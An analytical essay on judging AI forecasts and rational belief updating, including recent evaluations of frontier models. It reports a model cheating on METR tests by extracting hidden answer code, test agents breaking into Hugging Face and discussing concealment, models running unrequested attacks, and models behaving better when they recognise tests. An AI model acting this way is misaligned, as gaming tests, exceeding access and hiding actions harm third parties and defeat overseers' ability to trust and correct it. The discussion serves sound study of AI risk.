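By mid-2026, METR's test suite also had too few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, according to METR (2026), it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating, and METR endorsed neither figure.

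On 20 November 2026 METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR had added longer tasks, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. His account relies partly on a report in The Information. The models still fell short of people on work that calls for judgment, which is a large exception to any claim of expert-level ability because judgment is much of what people pay experts for.

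### Tests that models have used up

On problems with checkable answers, the claim that AI would soon reason at expert level has held up very well. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for the company's new model. The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems because Epoch AI, the research group behind the test, had corrected errors that affected 42% of FrontierMath as a whole. Those corrections could not explain a rise from 5% to 98%. With scores this high, however, Tier 4 can no longer distinguish between strong models.

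OpenAI also claimed 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's test, which puts the solver in unfamiliar interactive environments. The same day, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 62.7% for the same model using the foundation's standard software. The higher score came from a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working text. The lower score is the fair one for comparing models, and it is still far above the best score in March 2026, which was 0.5%.

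The way developers achieved such gains partly surprised both camps. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that recent improvements had come largely without larger training runs. Developers had instead used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to improve its reasoning. So Bengio was right to expect rapid progress in reasoning, but Sutskever, Chollet and LeCun also had a point that scale alone would not be enough. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl also warned that developers sometimes tune models to benchmarks in ways that don't carry over well to real use.

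### Whether AI speeds up AI research

Short timelines become more plausible if AI can help to build its successors. Until the autumn of 2026, there was little evidence that it could help much. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test that July in which METR had AI agents attempt a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% reduction cost about $2,500 in human work. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run. The best, Opus 4.8, cut the time by about 1.5%. At the estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have cut it by about 4%.

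Anthropic's own statements also suggested a modest effect. In August the company said it didn't believe its models had reached its threshold for speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one (Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). In September the technology writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*

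On 5 November METR published the results of 11 weeks inside Anthropic. Since October 2025, the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. Faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. On that estimate, if the pace had doubled with AI, it would have risen by only 20% without it.

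Outsiders had missed part of this because they couldn't see three unreleased models that were better than anything the public had used. METR concluded that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This finding supersedes the company's reassurance, but it doesn't show that Naam misread OpenAI's tasks, since METR examined only Anthropic. It is also compatible with the agents' poor results in the training contest, because they worked alone there, whereas Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant.

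In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported a much bigger effect, estimating that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were right for some kinds of work, the company as a whole wouldn't move 12 times as fast. If AI does 55% of the work 12 times as fast, and the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before, the total time falls to 0.45 + 0.55 / 12, or about half. The company would then move about twice as fast.

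METR is also unsure of its own estimate and thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that publishing the causes would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He may be right, but readers can't check much of METR's assessment for themselves.

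There are some grounds for doing so. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although the companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It has also contradicted Anthropic before, finding in May that the company's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). And METR apparently wasn't trying to confirm something it already believed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

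### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents that it believed it had isolated. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models. The Bulgarian outlet 24 Chasa reported a description by Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, in which the agents got in with administrator rights and discussed how to hide what they were doing. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

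This is close to what Hinton meant by subgoals and Russell by his coffee robot, since access to another company's computers was useful for getting a good score. The agents took over part of someone else's system without wishing to dominate, so this can happen even if LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't bring such a wish.

The incident is weaker evidence for a machine takeover. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test, so breaking into computers was their assignment, but they went after a target outside the test. The same behavior from an agent assigned to book flights would be much more alarming. Nothing in METR's conclusion suggests a plan that extended beyond the test.

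OpenAI then built a new test of whether a model exceeds its authority when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. In simulations run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, however, an early version of Astra with some safeguards switched off carried out an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The tests differ, but the institute's result deserves more weight as a check on whether the repair works in new situations, because a company can easily fix the failure it has just seen.

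METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so obvious, because this suggested that people would also notice more serious problems. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. That worry is reasonable, but someone who sees bad behaviour as a sign of danger and also suspects concealment whenever models behave well will grow more alarmed whatever the results, and so will learn nothing from the tests.

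### Novices in the laboratory

The evidence on misuse is more mixed. A common fear is that chatbots will help untrained people do dangerous work in biology. In a randomised trial published in 2026, 153 novices attempted a core sequence of laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

These percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The trial is good evidence that the models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have failed to find a statistically significant difference roughly seven times in ten. The models were also more than a year old by November 2026, and much had changed since.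 A sceptic can fairly say that this fear had little experimental support in 2025, but can't use the trial to dismiss the same fear about later systems.

Hinton's most immediate worry in 2023 is even harder to check against later events. He expected fake photos, videos and text to flood the internet until the average person could no longer know what was true. The economist Joshua Gans also expected a flood of fakes but thought people would turn to sources with a reputation to protect. Neither proposed a measurement that would show who was right.

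### What would count before a catastrophe

The absence of a catastrophe since 2023 is almost no evidence against the revised views. If there were a 20% risk of catastrophe over 20 years, spread evenly, the chance of getting through the first three and a half years without one would still be 96%. Someone who initially considered that estimate and zero risk equally likely should now put them at 49% and 51%. Even this small shift is too large, because Hinton and Bengio expected most of the danger to come after AI surpasses people.

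Observers have to look for earlier signs, and good behaviour in tests is a poor one. Bengio told CBS News that developers are like police who put speed detectors along a highway. Drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there, and AI systems already behave better when they recognise a test. More useful signs would come from situations that a system can't recognise as a test, or from failures that developers have already tried to repair.

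| What to watch | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Misbehaviour returns in stronger models after developers have trained it away | It stays away in tests that the developers have never seen |
| Access | Agents doing ordinary work acquire money or computers that the task doesn't require | Agents with broad access don't do so over many months, while outsiders read the logs |
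| Shutdown | Agents obstruct it although nobody told them to finish at all costs | Agents accept it even when they lose the task |
| Hidden aims | Researchers find plans inside a model that its answers conceal | Auditors reliably find aims that another team has planted, and then find none in released models |

The Hugging Face attack belongs in the second row, though the hacking assignment makes it a weak case. These signs bear on whether systems seek control and whether people can correct them. None would show that extinction is likely, because that would also require explaining why people would fail to recover.

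### Hinton's forecasts

Hinton's most famous forecast was wrong. At a Toronto conference usually dated to 2016, though Gans gives 2017, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists, and radiology is still a good career.

Hinton based his radiology forecast on how well neural networks recognise images, but what hospitals need depends on much else, including the rest of a radiologist's job and who is responsible for a mistake. In his warnings since 2023, he sometimes reasons in a similar way, from how networks learn to what machines and governments will do. The radiology forecast is a reason to trust him less when he makes such predictions.

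Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists was too early, but his old estimate for when machines would become smarter than people was probably too late. His record therefore doesn't show that he always expects too much of AI, and it gives no simple correction to apply to his next forecast.

His 2023 range of 5 to 20 years is hard to fault because he had so little confidence in it. Technology Times quotes him as saying that he "wouldn't rule out a year or two", or 100 years. The year or two has passed, and most of his listeners won't live long enough to check the 100 years. In November 2026 24 Chasa, citing the *Daily Mail*, reported that he was about to warn European leaders that AI could escape human control within three years unless they acted at once. Until recently he had expected such risks in about a decade, but he began to consider much earlier dates after learning of Christiano's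 forecasts. He also described machines smarter than people as very close, as he had in 2023.

His forecast of a major incident is easier to check. He told the *Guardian* that a "Chernobyl" could come in 2026 or 2027, and compared the summer's incidents with the much less harmful accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. His examples of a "Chernobyl" were a worldwide power cut caused by an AI attack and a hack that brings down the global payment system for a week (444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026)). NDTV Profit's *'Godfather Of AI' Accuses Altman, Musk And Zuckerberg Of Ignoring Risks* gives the same deadline and the same two kinds of disruption. These examples set a high bar, so a local blackout or a day of failed card payments shouldn't count as fulfilling the forecast.

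But Hinton said only that it could happen, and without a probability we can't say how wrong he was if it doesn't. Suppose he meant 50% and a sceptic would have said 5%. If 2027 ends without such an attack, that favours the sceptic by 95 to 50, about 2 to 1. If an AI attack takes down the payment system for a week, that favours Hinton by 10 to 1. Even then, people would have recovered, as he expects, so the event would support his warnings about harm much more than his warnings about extinction.

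### Bengio's window and LeCun's limits

Nobody can judge Bengio's main forecast yet, because the period in which he expects human-level AI begins in 2028. The forecast will prove too late if such a system arrives before then. His expectation that the gap in reasoning would narrow has held up well, and the stall he allowed for in 2024 has not happened.

LeCun's record varies by claim. His argument about accumulating errors suggested that models that write one word at a time would go wrong on long tasks. If we treat a task as a series of one-minute steps, a model with a four-minute horizon makes a fatal error on about 16% of steps, and a model with a 12-hour horizon does so on about 0.1%. Errors still accumulate, but developers have reduced them, or taught models to repair them, far faster than his argument led people to expect.

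His larger claim is that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and he hasn't softened it. In September 2026 Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* quoted him as calling them "not a viable path". High scores in mathematics and programming don't refute this, because he says the models lack an understanding of the physical world. He could also argue that a system with extra training in reasoning and a set of tools is no longer just a language model. That is partly fair, but if every successful addition counts as a departure from language models, nothing could disprove his claim. Robots would provide a better test. He would be wrong if a descendant of today's language models could run an unfamiliar kitchen as well as a person, without the kind of world model he proposes.

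## When repeated changes in one direction are a sign of error

Worried researchers have had several occasions since 2023 to become more worried. A person who grows more alarmed with every new model may only be slow to accept something he could have worked out at the start, even though each occasion can look like fresh evidence. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described this mistake in his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (May 2023). A company releases a system like GPT-4, people who had been calm about AI try it, and many of them become much more worried. That makes sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so soon, but if they had, they learned little from the release and should have been about that worried already.

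Carlsmith had made the mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI agents by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if the agents arrive (0.05 / 0.65). He then imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, and realised that he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. Rather than wait until such machines existed, he soon more than doubled his estimate.

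### Why a credence should equal its own expected value

Suppose a woman will learn tomorrow whether some event E has happened. Her credence in a claim today has to satisfy

credence today = P(E) × credence after E + P(not E) × credence after not-E

The chance that the claim is true is the chance that it is true and E happens, plus the chance that it is true and E doesn't happen. This sum is also the average of the credences she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. So if she expects to be more worried tomorrow on average, one of her numbers is wrong, and she should correct it today. The same reasoning works for any number of possible events and any number of days.

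It also limits how often a credence can grow a lot. Let *p* be her credence today and *c* the chance that it ever reaches *k* times *p*. Imagine that she writes down her credence the first time this happens, or at the end if it never does. The number she writes down must still average *p*. With chance *c* it is at least *kp*, and otherwise it can't be below zero, so

*p* ≥ *c* × *kp*, and therefore *c* ≤ 1/*k*

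Someone whose credence in a claim is 1% should think there is at most a 50% chance that her credence will ever reach 2%, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%. The chances should usually be lower, because they equal these limits only if her credence otherwise drops to zero. If it would otherwise end up at 0.5%, the chance of it reaching 10% is about 5%.

The limit is strictest for people with very low estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million, though he has since called even that too generous and doubts that such estimates are worth making. Someone with that estimate should see at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that they will ever reach 1%. If they then try an impressive new model and move to 1%, they must have thought such a model almost impossible, which few people who follow the field would say. The limit also applies to pessimists,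 so someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance that they will ever drop to 99%.

But Carlsmith warns against taking tiny numbers too literally. A person asked for the chance that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. The second answer is ten billion times the first even though the person has learned nothing, but this only shows that people can't handle such small numbers. The limit is more useful for estimates of about 1% or more, where people have some sense of the difference between a number and its double.

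### Changes that a reasonable person can foresee

People sometimes conclude that a rational person can never predict which way her opinion will move. That is wrong, because only the average change has to be zero. In Carlsmith's example, someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her credence today is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%

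She will probably become more worried, but she has no reason to raise her estimate now, because an 80% chance of it rising 8 points is exactly balanced by a 20% chance of it falling 32 points.

But suppose GPT-6 is too distant to frighten her, and she puts the risk at 20% instead of 50% if it turns out scary smart. Her credence today is then only 18%, but it will jump to 50% if she sees that the model is scary smart. Someone could exploit this with a bet. She agrees today that if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, because she expects the ticket to be worth $20 to her by then. If the model does turn out scary smart, she will think the ticket is worth $50 and still have to sell it for $30. Nobody could collect on such a ticket, but the bet shows that her two opinions are inconsistent.

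Katja Grace of AI Impacts suggested to Carlsmith another case in which worry should rise. A man in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if it exists, is big enough to kill him, so his risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, he will see a sign saying so after one mile. He will probably pass that point without seeing a sign, and his risk will then rise to 10%. A sceptic who expects AGI but thinks it will probably be harmless is in much the same position, and should become slightly more worried each year that progress doesn't stall. But the missing sign justifies a rise of only two points. To reach 50%, the man would need evidence about the waterfall's size, which the missing sign doesn't provide.

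Worry can fall just as predictably. Suppose someone sees a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in each of the next 24 years and none after that. The total risk is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or 21.4%. After one year without a catastrophe, it is 20.6%. She can be 99% sure in advance of this small drop. There is a 1% chance that the catastrophe happens that year and her estimate rises to 100% instead.

The same uneventful year of rapid progress can therefore reasonably make one person more worried and another less worried. But neither person should count only the evidence that points in one direction. Carlsmith recalls hearing a man say in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only theoretical ones for comfort. If seeing an AI deceive its users would have made this man more worried, he should have become at least a little less worried each time researchers looked for deception and didn't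 find it.

### Moving too much

A person can also change his mind too often even if he ends up where he started. If he updates correctly and his estimate is 20%, the chance that it ever reaches 30% is at most two in three, and the chance that it then ever returns to 20% is at most seven in eight. The chance of ten such round trips is at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, which is under half a percent.

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Augenblick and Rabin turn this idea into a general test. They define *movement* as the sum of a person's squared changes in credence, and *uncertainty* as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the person's credence. Uncertainty is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a rational person, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

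To prove that expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty over one step, let *p* be today's credence and *r* tomorrow's, which must average *p*. The expected movement is the average of (*r* − *p*)², which equals the average of *r*² minus *p*². The expected fall in uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*) minus the average of *r*(1 − *r*), which simplifies to the same expression because *r* averages *p*.

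Suppose a man's credence goes from 10% to 30%, down to 20% and up to 50%. His movement is 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.14. His uncertainty started at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and since uncertainty can't fall below zero, 0.09 is the most movement he should have expected, however long he watched. His uncertainty has now risen to 0.25, so if he eventually learns the answer, he should expect another 0.25 of movement on the way, for a total of 0.39.

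That alone doesn't show that he reasons badly, because the rule concerns averages, and up to one in five rational people who start at 10% will reach 50% at some point. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a single path from 10% would need movement above 1.64 before an observer could reject rationality with 95% confidence. An average of 0.14 over a thousand unrelated questions would be much stronger evidence of error, because luck could hardly explain it. But the questions have to be unrelated, and a thousand people who revise their P(doom) after the same few releases are much closer to one path than to a thousand.

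Even practised forecasters revise their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin looked at more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved on average 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one event tended to do the same on others. Prices in a large sports-betting market showed almost no excess movement once the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

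The test is poor at detecting the mistake that worries Carlsmith. Someone who climbs from 10% to 100% in nine steps of ten points has a movement of 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, exactly the expected amount. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting drift toward one answer. For researchers who only become more worried, the 1/*k* limit is a more useful check. At most one in ten of them should have a tenfold rise, even if each step was small.

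### What Hinton and Bengio could have foreseen

If Bengio put the chance of human-level AI within 20 years at 10% before he changed his mind and 90% afterwards, his credence grew ninefold, so beforehand he should have given at most an 11% chance to ever making such a change. His odds would have gone from 1:9 to 9:1, which takes a Bayes factor of 81. ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have to be 81 times more likely if human-level AI is coming within 20 years than if it isn't. They are weaker evidence than that, since good chatbots could also come from an approach that later stalls.

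Whichever low starting figure we assume, much of Bengio's change was probably a correction of an earlier error and not a response to news. This fits his own account of why he had ignored the danger, but it doesn't make his new forecast wrong. Carlsmith thinks that a person who finds his old estimate badly mistaken should say "oops", and shouldn't keep his new one low to look consistent.

Some of the news was foreseeable. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published *scaling laws*, which describe how a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers add computing power, data and connections. Anyone who trusted them could expect models to keep getting better at predicting text. But the laws don't predict at what point a model will be able to explain a joke or hold a conversation, the abilities that impressed Hinton and Bengio.

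A careful reader of the trends in 2020 could also have ended up with long timelines, and would have had good reason to shorten them later. OpenAI had estimated in 2018 that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Some people calculated that at that rate such runs would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, and concluded that progress would soon have to slow unless AGI came first. The doubling time was probably closer to 6 to 10 months, so growth could last longer. The early scaling laws had also underestimated how much developers could gain from a given amount of computing power.

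Part of Hinton's reversal didn't depend on new evidence. Engineers could copy and average a network's weights long before 2023, so he could have compared digital copies with brains at almost any point in his career. The expectation rule doesn't cover this case, because it applies to someone who has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what he knows, and real people haven't. A chess player can stare at a position for ten minutes before seeing a forced win. His estimate of his chances then rises sharply without any new evidence, and the rise corrects his earlier mistake of missing the win.

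Hinton has moved his predicted dates earlier three times, in 2023, 2025 and 2026. This is weak evidence that he keeps reacting too slowly, because if each move were equally likely to go either way, all three would still go in the same direction one time in four.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, has published a much fuller record. The group released a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland thought AGI had an even chance of arriving. By AGI they mean a system that at least equals the best human experts in practically all mental work. The last row of the table adds the change they announced in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

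| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's 2018 date is reconstructed from a forecast of a 30% chance by 2040. Several newspapers exaggerated his later change of mind by comparing 2027, the year he had once thought *most likely*, with his new 50% date. His 50% date was already 2028 when the scenario came out.

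Lifland moved his date earlier in five consecutive revisions between 2021 and April 2025. Someone who noticed the pattern might have advised him to choose an even earlier date. That advice would have looked bad by November 2025, because his next two revisions had moved the date later, but it would have looked good a year after that.

The reasons for his five moves are more informative than their direction. In July 2022 he moved because models had done much better on tests of mathematics and general knowledge than he and other forecasters had predicted. In mid-2024 he moved at least partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines. In 2021 he had deliberately discounted such people's forecasts because he thought people interested in AI safety lean toward short timelines.

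In 2021 he roughly agreed with a forecast that gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. A year later he put the chance at about 20%, and the 50% date he gave in mid-2024 implies a chance of about 50% for AGI by 2036. If transformative AI and AGI are treated as the same target, his credence grew at most fivefold, and a rational person could have given a rise that large up to a 20% chance in advance. His movement was about 0.10, against a starting uncertainty of 0.09. Neither result suggests a serious error.

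Revisions to a forecast date are much harder to judge than revisions to a probability. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of revised estimates of a quantity can come from a rational person, if nothing limits the values that the quantity might take. The date by which a forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely to have arrived can even move predictably. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, that date is always about six and a half years away, so it moves one year later every year that AGI doesn't arrive. A forecaster who keeps postponing AGI may therefore be calculating correctly, though he may also be making excuses.

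In April 2026 the group subtitled its update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo moved his date for an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He did so mainly for two reasons. Newer measurements persuaded him that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. He also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With four-month doublings, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months, a third of the total change. That third came from his impression of a model, and he could have asked himself earlier how he would react to one with Opus 4.6's scores.

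Revisions in both directions are somewhat reassuring, since someone who only looked for reasons to be alarmed wouldn't have pushed back their AGI forecast in 2025. But they also add to movement, and a forecaster who reacts to noise will go back and forth too. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make its forecasts less uncertain. Its reply, an informal version of Augenblick and Rabin's rule, was that uncertainty should fall on average "or else we're messing something up", though it could easily rise in a given year.

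In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly earlier dates, with somewhat more confidence, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of forecasting when an automated coder would arrive had given him almost the same answer, though the authors admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views. They also began to assume that AI would advance as fast as technically possible, without deliberate slowdowns, so their new forecasts are not strictly comparable with their previous ones.

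Less than three months later, they revised their forecasts by much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slowed development substantially. They meant AI systems that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had thought there was a 50% chance of this happening before 2029, and Lifland had put the 50% date around 2030. They changed their forecasts mainly because METR found that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before.

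The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new dates are an improvement but that people should have made many of these changes months earlier. He asks what they had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, when the companies were already describing rapid internal progress. He has a point. By his account, Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report, which makes METR's figure of about 1.9 a modest surprise.

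Kokotajlo has a defence, however. Outsiders had reason to distrust a company's account of its own progress, and Anthropic's formal report in August had understated the acceleration. Thezvi also says that Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance. If so, his large change is consistent with his earlier beliefs, since an event he thought that unlikely can justify a big change. He can still be criticised for the 4% estimate, especially as he had just become more confident. Anyone who says that METR only confirmed what they already knew should hardly have changed their view at all.

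Many people in AI safety became more alarmed in the same few weeks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that they belong to a small community and were reacting to a redacted report. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is alarmed herself, agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence. Readers who can't see the data should probably expect to change their views again when more of it appears, but they have no good way to predict the direction.

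### Adopting an expert's future opinion

A rational expert's credence today already equals the average of what it might be later. So if experts keep becoming more worried, an observer has reason to adopt the even more worried opinion he expects them to hold in five years only if he thinks something is wrong with their current one, either because he knows something they don't or because he thinks they are reacting too slowly.

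Someone who expects his opinion to change should adopt the later opinion now only if he also believes it will be better. Carlsmith gives the example of a man with a fear of flying who knows he will think a crash much more likely once he is on the plane. He shouldn't raise his estimate at home, because his fear isn't evidence about the plane. Similarly, an observer has no reason to adopt in advance an opinion that an expert will pick up from worried friends.

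Suppose an expert puts the risk at 10%, and an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that the expert will be at 30% in five years and a 40% chance that the expert will still be at 10%. If the observer fully trusts the expert's later judgment, the observer's own estimate today should be the average of those outcomes, 22%, rather than 30%. If the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that any rise would come only from fashion, and would stay at 10% in that case, the estimate should be 16%.

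People who say they will worry once the experts do should likewise already be somewhat worried if they think the experts might come to worry. For example, a woman might put the risk below 0.1% but say she would put it above 1% if a leading scientific journal published a convincing paper on the danger. If she thinks such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing, she should already put the risk above 0.1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Carlsmith made this point in 2023, when many experts had just become worried. Anyone who had been waiting for that should have asked years earlier how likely it was.

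### Gut feeling and abstract belief

Carlsmith thinks he was slow because his gut didn't believe what he had accepted in the abstract. He first heard about AI risk in 2013 and laughed. Later he found the arguments strong, but he couldn't picture the danger. When he asked someone at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute how to imagine an AI killing him, the person said "whirling knives". He had expected language models to improve quickly, but some part of him was still surprised when he used the new ones.

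In April 2023 he saw a paper in which researchers put 25 AI characters into a small simulated town, where the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. He immediately felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation, although the paper gave him no new information. A friend had told him months before that such simulations were coming, and he had agreed.

Bengio similarly took a familiar argument seriously only after he had used a chatbot. Carlsmith compares this to receiving a terminal diagnosis. Everybody knows that they will die, but a patient who sees his scans and hears how many months he may have left often feels he has learned it for the first time. If he then lives differently, and thinks he should have lived that way before, he could have made the change without the scans.

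Even once people feel AI risk in their gut, that feeling isn't a reliable guide. It can turn into panic, as on the plane, or it can fade. Carlsmith notes that people get used to AI quickly, and that an ability they once thought frightening can seem harmless when it arrives on an ordinary day. He tends to trust his later, better-informed self, but he insists that this has to work both ways, so if he meets an advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, that is evidence too.

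In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A striking demonstration of a model is weak evidence if everyone expected it, while years of steady improvement are strong evidence but make little impression on most people. The study wasn't about AI, though, and a demonstration is strong evidence for anyone who really thought that what it showed was impossible.

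One remedy is for researchers to write down numbers, before the next model comes out, for how likely it is to have certain abilities and how worried they would be if it did or didn't have them. If the model then does what a researcher expected and his worry still jumps past the number he wrote, he knows that his feelings have only now caught up with his expectations, or that he has panicked. Bengio did half of this in 2016, when he set his test for understanding language, but he didn't say how worried he would be when a machine passed it.

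## Which reversals reach the public, and how many count as separate evidence

Researchers can check their own changes of mind against forecasts they wrote down earlier. Most other people hear about these changes from the news, which doesn't give them a fair sample of researchers' views. Editors have good reason to report that a pioneer has turned against his work, but hardly any reason to report that another pioneer's views haven't changed.

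O'Brien published his story two days after Hinton's departure from Google became public. It opens with computer scientists who helped build today's AI and now warn of its dangers, and it quotes Hinton and Bengio on those dangers. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, appears in one sentence, which gives his employer and his prize but not his opinion. O'Brien did include disagreement, quoting Aidan Gomez and Margaret Mitchell, but someone who read only this story would learn that two of the prizewinners were alarmed without learning that the third disagreed.

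Reports can also add reversals that never happened, as some did with Andrej Karpathy's ten-year forecast.

### A headline and a count

As an invented example, suppose 100 researchers are prominent enough that the press would report it if they became alarmed about AI. Each has a 6% chance of publicly reversing their view if the danger is real and a 2% chance if it isn't, and they decide independently. An observer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real.

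| What the observer learns | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Bayes factor | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher he named in advance reversed | 6% | 2% | 3 | 14% |
| At least one of the 100 reversed | 99.8% | 86.7% | 1.15 | 6% |
| Exactly six of the 100 reversed | 16.6% | 1.1% | 14.5 | 43% |
| Exactly one of the 100 reversed | 1.3% | 27.1% | 0.05 | 0.3% |

If 100 people might reverse their views, at least one probably will even if AI is harmless, so the news that somebody did is almost no evidence that AI is dangerous. A reader who then learns that nobody else did should become much less worried than he was before he saw the headline.

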